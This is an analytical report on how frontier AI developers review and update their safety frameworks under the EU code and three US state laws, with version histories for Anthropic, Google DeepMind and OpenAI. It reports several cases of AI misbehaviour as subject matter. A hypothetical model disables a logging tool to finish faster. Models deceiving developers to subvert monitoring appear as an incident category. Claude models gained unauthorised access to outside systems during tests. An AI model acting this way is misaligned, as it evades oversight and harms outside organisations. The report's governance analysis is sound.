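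The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) proposed a shorter interval. A company would have assessed its framework's adequacy within four weeks of notifying the AI Office about a model, or every six months, whichever came sooner. It would have assessed its adherence to the framework separately for each model, six months after placing that model on the market. The company would have given both results to the part of its management body that supervises the executives.

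The adequacy assessment in that draft had to cover the following nine months. Assessments were due every six months, so each outlook would have overlapped with the next by three months, leaving some margin if an assessment was late or a model arrived early. The final text sets both the outlook and the interval at twelve months, which removes that margin.

The second draft only encouraged companies to assess their frameworks more often if the risks changed or a serious incident occurred, but the final text commits them to an early assessment. A developer whose models gain important capabilities several times a year could have to do more assessments under the final code than under the draft. However, this depends on the developer recognising the grounds for an early assessment when they arise, whereas a six-month deadline would have applied whether or not it recognised them.

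The second draft also proposed performance indicators, such as a positive assessment from an external auditor and a comparison with the frameworks of similar providers. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) removed all the indicators as part of simplifying the text.

The third draft still required an adequacy assessment for each model, due four weeks after the company notified the Commission. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to delete this requirement because companies would usually have to submit misleading forecasts and risk plans before they had finished training the model. This is a fair objection to predicting the risks of an unfinished model, but a weaker one to checking early whether the framework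 is ready for it. The final text keeps the four-week deadline only for confirming the framework. The paper also asked that companies report only confirmed serious incidents, not near misses. This request did not fully succeed, since near misses are still among the grounds for an early framework assessment.

According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, a group of members of the European Parliament objected to the final text, alleging that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency provisions and weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk.

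### Signatories and developments in 2026

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, and xAI, which has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list includes large US developers, European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI, and business software companies such as IBM and ServiceNow. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it.

Not every company on the list owes framework assessments, because the chapter's duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that neither have nor plan such a model may still sign the chapter. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

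The Commission's page for the code still presents the version of 10 July 2025, so the twelve-month rule and its ambiguities remain. A Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, exists to help companies apply the code consistently. It would be an obvious place to settle which model starts the twelve-month period and whether an early assessment restarts it.

The most relevant guidance of 2026 is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October, which interprets Commitment 8 and offers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It should help a company decide who should lead a framework assessment and who should check the result, but it is not about the timing rules in Measure 1.3.

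Recent incidents may also show how the early triggers work in practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and how they changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. A company that had assessed its framework after such an incident could use that assessment in its answer.

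In the incidents, AI agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that this raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The code is clearer than the Act on this point. A framework must take account of models that a company is still developing or uses only internally, and a model that is not on the market can also be grounds for an early assessment. An escape during testing could therefore oblige a signatory to assess its framework at once, even though the twelve-month period for that model has not started.

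## How changes to frameworks are published, and how often companies have made them

In the United States, the public will usually hear about an annual review only if it leads the company to change its framework. Under California's section 22757.12, a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois have the same requirement. All three states apply it whether or not the change came from an annual review.

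### What counts as material

None of the three statutes defines "material", so each company makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. A reasonable test is whether the change could affect what the company does about a catastrophic risk. Raising the threshold at which the company must add filters against biological weapons would meet this test, while correcting a spelling mistake would not.

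A short change to a framework can be important. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a single footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy about the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision on its page of policy updates, but it was arguably material because it narrowed the group of thieves the company had promised to defend against. Anthropic published the change and its reasons even though SB 53 was not yet law.

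A company's own description of a change can also be inconsistent about how much the change matters. In April 2026 Anthropic redefined the point at which it considers AI research to be automated. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes that update as "mostly clarificatory" and, in the next sentence, as involving "some substantive changes". If a company cited the first description as a reason not to publish such an update, an attorney general could cite the second in response.

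A company could also transform its framework through a series of small edits, treating each one as immaterial. The statutes have no rule for assessing the edits' combined effect. Anthropic avoids this problem by logging every version. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on policy changes since the previous risk report, so readers can see several updates together.

### When the 30 days begin

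The 30 days run from the change, not from the discovery that prompted it. Suppose a company finds on 1 March that users can easily get around its filters. After debating a new testing rule, it adopts the rule on 1 September and publishes it on 1 October. The company has met the deadline, but the public has waited 214 days to learn that the old rule was inadequate.

The statutes also leave unclear when a company "makes" a modification. It could be the day the board approves the new text or the day the text takes effect. On either reading, a company can use a new rule before publishing it. If a company relaxes a threshold on 1 June and releases a model under it on 10 June, it can wait until 1 July to publish the change. It must publish a transparency report with the model, but for three weeks outsiders would compare the test results in that report with the old threshold.

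### Justifications, redactions and weaker rules

The law sets no minimum content for a justification, so a single sentence might be enough. The company does not have to supply evidence, mark the altered passages or identify the changes that weaken the framework. But it cannot invent a reason, because California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

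A company may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind it allows. Redactions are likely to matter most when a change follows a security failure. If a company tightened its rules because an intruder had found a way to access its model weights, it would have good grounds for withholding the most informative part of its explanation.

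The 30-day rule applies equally to changes that strengthen a framework and changes that weaken it. A company may raise a threshold, drop a test or lengthen an interval if it publishes the new text with a reason and the framework still covers the ten required topics. Under the US laws, the main restraint on weakening a framework is that other people can read the new version and object. The EU code is stricter because a signatory's updates must keep its framework at the state of the art.

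### Voluntary policies and legal frameworks

Some companies now have two documents, and the 30-day rule applies only to the one that serves as the legal framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under California law and a public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026 and said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

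California's requirement to publish a framework took effect 147 days before that announcement. If OpenAI was complying in the meantime, another document must have served as its framework, most likely the Preparedness Framework.

A company that weakened only its voluntary policy would probably not have to justify the change under state law. It might have to if its legal framework relied on the weakened passage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. An attorney general could argue that a change to that appendix also modifies the legal framework.

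Companies' voluntary policies are still the best evidence of how often they revise their rules, because these policies predate all of the laws. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta with its Frontier AI Framework and xAI with its Risk Management Framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the longest records.

### Anthropic's nine versions

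Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Days since previous version | Main change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version | To offer other companies an example |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | New capability thresholds; a general case for safety replaces tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests can miss new risks and go out of date |
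| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | More kinds of insider excluded from the security standard | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Anthropic's own plans separated from its recommendations for the industry | One developer cannot keep overall risk low alone |
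| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | AI research threshold redefined; freedom to pause confirmed | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, gains powers over external review | None in the changelog |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised | To match the threat of concern more closely |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold redefined again; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted risk reports | The threshold was hard to define; some information was too sensitive to share widely |

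The median interval between updates to the policy is about 44 days, but only two updates, versions 2.0 and 3.0, were complete rewrites. Version 2.0 came 392 days after version 1.0, and version 3.0 came 497 days after version 2.0. Most of the other updates changed one or two provisions.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why a company might need to revise the same rule several times. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, and version 3.1 specified the first. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress steady. These details matter because crossing the threshold can require the company to get an external review of its risk reports.

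Version 2.0 came with something close to a published review. Anthropic checked how well it had followed the first version and identified four shortfalls:

- It had completed its latest evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
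- Evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk. It then lengthened the evaluation interval to six months, explaining that a three-month cycle had forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The explanation is plausible and the missed deadline was minor, but the case shows that a company can respond to breaking its own rule by relaxing it. The US laws would also allow this.

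Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has put many of its specific goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can revise without issuing a new version of the policy. The policy's changelog therefore no longer records every change to the company's plans. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company removed a goal on 19 October 2026 after completing it early. The goal was to build an internal system at least as good at defeating Anthropic's filters as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot achieve it, though it does not treat the goals as firm commitments.

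### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it has never left more than a year between versions.

| Version | Date | Days since previous version | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 | Included exploratory warning levels for deceptive reasoning |
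| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 | Threshold for harmful manipulation; safety reviews extended to some large internal deployments |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 | Lower tier of thresholds for less extreme risks; stronger recommended security |

Version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says version 3.0 draws on lessons from using the earlier versions, collaboration with outside experts and developing industry practice. It also explains individual changes. For example, Google extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that can greatly accelerate AI research, because these models might be dangerous even while only the company's own staff are using them.

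The explanation for version 3.1 is much less detailed. Only one of the six changelog entries in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a purpose. Google's update to the 2025 announcement adds that the lower thresholds should help it spot less extreme risks sooner. As Rijo notes, three of the six changes are editorial, including a new glossary, and hardly need a reason. The merger of the misalignment section, on models that pursue unintended goals, with the section on AI research does need one. Misalignment gained a defined process for limiting risk, but its own threshold now belongs to the lower tier, for harm that is "significant but not severe". The changelog gives no reason for choosing that tier. An unexplained entry like this would be a good test if a court had to decide how much explanation a "justification" requires.

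The one change with a purpose is that Google now recommends a higher level of security for models that cross its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction by excluding more kinds of insider from its own standard, saying that they added little risk. Both companies published reasons for their changes.

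### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, labelled a beta, on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The second version (OpenAI, 2025) is dated 15 April 2025, 484 days later. OpenAI appears not to have published a third version by 5 December 2026, 599 days after the second.

OpenAI was still using the document this year. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the framework's critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI therefore relied on a voluntary policy for one of its most serious risk decisions of the year, more than two months after publishing a separate framework for legal purposes.

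The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is a new document, not a third version of the Preparedness Framework. It has its own risk tiers and update procedure.

### Intervals of more than a year

Two completed intervals between framework versions lasted more than a year, one at Anthropic (392 days) and one at OpenAI (484 days). Both ended before any of the state laws took effect. OpenAI also appears to have gone more than a year since last updating its Preparedness Framework, but California's annual review requirement applies to the company's much newer Frontier Governance Framework.

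These gaps don't prove that a company failed to review its policy, since it may have examined the whole document after ten months and found nothing worth changing. A new version is equally weak evidence of a full review. Anthropic's version 2.2, for example, changed a footnote, which doesn't show that the company had reconsidered its biological thresholds or internal governance. Version dates are useful mainly for showing how long a particular rule stayed in force.

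### What the companies promise about reviews

The current frameworks differ in how firmly they commit the company to a review.

| Framework | How often | What prompts an earlier review or update | Publication of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No fixed interval for reviewing the policy's adequacy; outside check of procedures "on approximately an annual basis" | A designated officer proposes updates "as needed" | On or before the effective date, with a changelog |
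| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | "At least once a year" | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that adequacy or adherence "has been materially undermined" | List of versions and main changes; no deadline |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "At least once every 12 months" | Changes in law, capabilities, safeguards or industry practice, and incidents affecting the industry | Material updates within 30 days, with justifications in a changelog |

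Google DeepMind makes the most complete promise about the review itself. The promise closely follows the EU code's two-part assessment of adequacy and adherence. Google also lists the evidence reviewers will use as needed, including evaluation results, outside research and its own record of adherence.

Anthropic's policy has the strictest rule on publication, under which a new version should be public no later than the day it takes effect. Its promises about review are narrower. Anthropic will "regularly" review how it implements the policy, and the roughly annual outside check covers whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right executives had signed every risk report without asking whether the policy's thresholds still made sense. A promise that meets the state's annual review duty belongs in the separate SB 53 compliance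 framework.

OpenAI counts its twelve months "from the Effective Dates" of the California law and the EU code. For California, this means a first assessment by the end of 2026, but the wording is less clear about later ones. If each twelve-month period starts on 1 January, consecutive assessments could be almost two years apart, as under the calendar-year reading of SB 53. The EU code itself counts from a different date, the day a company places its model on the market.

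The content of OpenAI's assessment also depends on the jurisdiction. Every assessment will consider whether the framework is adequate, but OpenAI's promise to draw up a plan when it finds that it has not followed the framework applies only "for the EU Code of Practice". OpenAI has apparently limited its promises to Californians to what their statute clearly requires.

The three companies also give different people control over changes, and Anthropic is the clearest about who approves them. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates and decides which ones are required, while two board-level bodies see material updates "for oversight". Google refers only to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies".

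### Anthropic's version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and removed the central promise of its earlier policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

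The new policy lists Anthropic's plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns, and Anthropic commits only to the plans. The two differ greatly for the most capable models. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not exploit or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour, but Anthropic does not guarantee that these measures will be enough.

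Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company that stopped could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says it abandoned its lists of controls for future models because it had found them "overly rigid". Anthropic (2026) announced the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

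An obvious criticism of version 3.0 is that it withdraws a safety commitment when competitors are moving ahead, which is when the commitment matters most. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose. The replacement is also harder to check. Outsiders could ask under the old policy whether the company had the required safeguards, but much now depends on whether an argument for safety is strong enough, and Anthropic concedes that people may judge this very differently.

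Anthropic still promises to delay development under some conditions. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match. But it expects to often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds, and a company can nearly always find some doubt about what its rivals are doing.

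Anthropic's argument is a reasonable objection to promising to stop alone for years while others continue. It is a weaker objection to a short pause to fix a specific fault, which would reduce the company's influence only slightly. Version 3.1 partly addressed this by stating that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, but the company had always had that freedom, and it is much weaker than an obligation. Version 3.0 improves disclosure by requiring regular public reports on the risks from Anthropic's models, but it weakens the commitment to act on their findings.

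### OpenAI's second version

Critics also objected to OpenAI's revision of April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even one that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. Previously, OpenAI had said it would not release anything above "medium risk". The company also stopped managing the risk of manipulation through this framework, and planned to rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models.

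OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the same revision differently. The company said it was focusing on the risks that matter most, strengthening its requirements for reducing them and explaining more clearly how it evaluates models. It argued that safety would depend more on real-world safeguards as models became more capable.

The change for high-risk models may be smaller than it sounds. A model can be dangerous without safeguards and acceptably safe with them, so a rule that allows release with good safeguards is not necessarily weaker than one that forbids releasing models whose risk remains high after safeguards. Much depends on how effective the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objects that the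 sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

The provision on rivals is harder to defend as a clarification, because it makes one company's safeguards depend partly on the least cautious company with a comparable model. OpenAI can reply that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can get the same capability elsewhere. That is true only if releasing the second model adds almost no danger, and it may add more if that model is cheaper, easier to use or available to many more people.

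Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted this reasoning. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind can take account of similar models that are already public and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. Anthropic's version 3.0 also allows comparisons with competitors, but it has the clearest procedural check of the three companies. If such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report.

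OpenAI later brought manipulation back into one of its frameworks, the Frontier Governance Framework, which lists it as a systemic risk. It probably did so because the EU code requires signatories to address that risk. But OpenAI still considers monitoring for manipulation after release better than testing for it beforehand, and has defined risk tiers only for the framework's other three categories.

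The 30-day rule would probably not have changed either of these revisions if it had applied, because both companies published the new text promptly and gave reasons. It would have required OpenAI to justify its revision, but not to answer the objection about rivals or restore the earlier limit.

### Announcements of completed reviews

SB 53 does not require a company to announce that it has completed an annual review, and the published change records are not designed for that purpose. Anthropic's policy changelog (through July 2026) and Google DeepMind's (through April) list new versions but no completed SB 53 reviews. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to complete an assessment but reports no result.

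## Duties that apply between yearly reviews

The state laws that require an annual review also require companies to produce other documents during the year. Each has its own deadline, and most follow an event such as a model release or an accident. The EU code has similar duties, including updates to the Model Report.

| Duty | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (all three states) | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | By the time of deployment |
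| Internal-use summary (all three states) | Passage of time | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | A state agency, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report (California) | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Date, reason it qualifies, short description | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
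| Incident report (New York and Illinois) | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | Date, reason it qualifies, short description | New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services; Illinois: the emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours |
| Urgent disclosure (all three states) | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The incident | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
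| Model Report update (EU) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds | Revised report and changelog | AI Office | A reasonable time; before release if the company is changing the model itself |
| Regular Model Report update (EU) | Passage of time, for a signatory's most capable models | Revised report and changelog | AI Office | At least every six months, with three exceptions |
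| Serious incident report (EU) | Awareness that a model was involved | Harm, chain of events, the model's role, response | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

In California and New York, these duties clearly start on the same dates as the framework duty, but the start dates in Illinois are less clear. *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, states that many of the act's substantive duties begin in 2028. However, in its sections on frameworks and incidents, the act applies that date only to the framework itself and the independent audit. The Illinois duties in the table therefore presumably start on 1 January 2027, with the rest of the act.

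### Transparency reports

The basic facts that smaller developers must publish, such as a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, would not help anyone judge a framework. Large developers' summaries are more useful because they cover the risk assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. California lets companies put all this in a longer document such as a system card, the technical report that many developers already publish with a new model.

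A series of these reports could show that a test is becoming less useful. Suppose a company's reports on three successive models show that 40, 80 and then 97 percent of the volunteers in its laboratory study succeeded with the model's help. Readers of the third report could see that the test is near its ceiling and will not distinguish the next model from this one. But the law requires only summaries, so the company could leave out the percentages and state in each report that the model remained below the threshold.

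Illinois requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could make results easier to compare across models and companies, but the General Assembly did not specify a common format or common measures, and companies that run different tests will still produce figures that can't be compared.

The duty to publish a transparency report applies only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A developer could therefore use a powerful new model internally for a year without publishing a report on it.

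The company also has considerable control over when a modified model needs a new report, because its own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. If it makes small improvements to a model every month, none of them may meet that standard, even if the model at the end of the year is far more capable than the one in the published report. The statutes have no rule for adding the changes together.

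### Internal-use summaries

Internal-use summaries partly fill the gap left by unreleased models. They could also give the earliest warning of a problem, since developers normally use a model before anyone else can. For example, engineers might let a new model run experiments overnight and find that it has switched off a logging tool to finish sooner. If the framework assumes that staff can always check the logs, that assumption has failed before any customer has used the model.

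The three-month deadline sets how often a company must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, not how often it must assess that risk. The framework must describe how the company assesses the risk, but the statutes set no minimum frequency. A company that carried out one assessment a year could argue that it had nothing to send in the other three quarters.

Companies may also replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule. In California, the company specifies the schedule and informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The office does not have to agree, so if it considered a yearly schedule unreasonable, the state would have to contest it afterwards. The New York State Senate bill changed "specified" to "requested" and added that the state's office must agree, so a company there needs approval before it can report less often.

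The Illinois wording falls between the two. The company specifies the schedule and communicates it "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". Grammatically, the agency's agreement could apply to the schedule or only to the updates. The first reading makes more sense, since an agency has little reason to approve updates to a schedule it could not reject.

The public will not see these summaries. California exempts them from its Public Records Act, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. The agencies may notice that a company's internal findings no longer fit its published framework, but only if they compare the summaries with the framework themselves.

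A company's framework may also say too little about internal use for a finding to contradict it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, even an alarming internal discovery might not put Anthropic in breach of its framework, and the company would have less legal reason to change it.

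### Incident reports in the three states

The three states recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

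Only the last kind of incident can occur before anyone is hurt. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them to injure anyone, the company would have strong evidence that its security rules were inadequate, but the theft would not be a critical safety incident. The discovery of a reliable way around the filters against biological weapons would not be one either. The incident reports will therefore miss many of the failures that matter most for keeping a framework up to date.

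California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to a July 2026 guide in the National Law Review. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, but counts them either from that point or from the developer's "determination" that there was an incident. A developer that investigated for a month before making a determination could therefore argue in New York, but not in Illinois, that its report was on time.

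These reports can be short. A developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it in "a short and plain statement". It may, but need not, file an amended report if it learns more. Neither New York nor Illinois requires an analysis of the cause. A regulator could therefore learn that a model had deceived its developer without learning which safeguard failed or whether the framework had required it.

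The public will get even less, because the individual reports are confidential and each state will publish only anonymised information, once a year. California's first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the listing for the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

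Short reporting deadlines are also useful only if the company finds the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth case, which had happened in January, only in August, while assembling material to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

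On the published facts, these cases probably fall outside all four categories of critical safety incident, because Anthropic reports no injury or catastrophic harm and attributes the internet access to a configuration error. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the cases to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already changed some of its practices by then. The state laws' incident provisions would probably not have required Anthropic to report the cases, let alone reconsider its framework.

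### Model Reports and incident reports in the EU

A Model Report contains a signatory's justification for treating one model's risks as acceptable. Under Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The code gives five examples:

- A condition that the company itself had listed as one that would invalidate its justification has come about.
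- The model's capabilities or behaviour have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training or access to new tools.
- People's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the company's tests, or much better testing methods have appeared.

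In the first example, the company commits itself in advance. It might write that it considers a model safe as long as skilled testers need several days to defeat its filters. If a tester then defeats them in twenty minutes, the company cannot easily dismiss the result. The last example covers a problem that can arise even if the model doesn't change. If researchers show that a standard test greatly underestimates what models can do, the company may need to update its report on an old model, and it should also ask why its framework relies on that test.

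The company should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it. If the company is deliberately changing a model, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before making the changed version available. This rule is stricter than the US rule on substantially modified models because the code itself lists some of the changes that count.

There is also a fixed deadline. For models among its most capable on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. It can skip the update in three cases:

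- The model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed since the last report.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is as safe as an accepted reference model, or safer, for every systemic risk the company has identified.

If a company delivers its Model Report on 1 March 2027 and then keeps improving the model, an update is due by 1 September, unless the company will release a more capable model before the end of September. A company that releases a stronger model every few months may therefore rarely owe a regular update, but the AI Office will still receive a Model Report on each new model.

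These updates give the company several chances to notice faults in its framework. Each requires the results of a full risk assessment, so staff must apply the framework's rules again and may find that some no longer fit. The report must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. An AI Office official could compare those plans with the framework and ask whether it has suitable tests for the planned changes. The Office receives the updated report within five business days of its confirmation, though a signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report.

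The EU deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for certain violations of fundamental rights. The deadline is counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured.

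Signatories must also submit an intermediate report at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This analysis is far more useful for judging a framework than the short statement that New York and Illinois require.

### Whether an event obliges a company to review its framework

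A signatory to the EU code must assess its framework early if an event gives it reasonable grounds to doubt the framework. The US texts contain no such requirement. Their sentence on annual review does not mention releases, internal findings or incidents. The provisions on those events require a company to publish a report, send a summary or notify an agency, but not to review its framework.

Some of the topics that a framework must cover come close to requiring a review of the framework itself between yearly reviews. A framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally, but that review covers one model's results, not the framework's rules. The framework must also describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but a company could respond by fixing a filter and suspending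 some accounts without asking whether its rules had allowed the failure.

The connection exists only if the company creates it through its framework's update criteria, as OpenAI has done for new capabilities and incidents affecting the industry.

The ban on false statements might sometimes have a similar effect. If a company states in its framework that its filters reliably block requests for help with weapons, and an incident shows that they do not, leaving the sentence online could amount to a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. An attorney general could argue this, but the company might reply that it made the statement in good faith when it published the framework. Even if the attorney general won, the company could comply with the law by correcting that one sentence.

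Between annual reviews, the company must keep following its current framework. If it discovers that a required test is useless, it must keep running the test until it amends the framework. It can add a better test immediately, but the statutes do not require it to do so before the next annual review, and perhaps not even then.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic voluntarily publishes broad assessments of its models' risks more often than the state laws require it to review its framework. It released the first in this series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on 28 October 2025 as practice for possible future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the risk that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 would act against human intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. They judged the risk very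 low but not fully negligible.

With version 3.0 of that policy, in February 2026, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months. The first is dated 24 February, 119 days after the pilot. The second, which covers the company's models as of 15 July, followed in August, so it either met the six-month limit or missed it by no more than a week.

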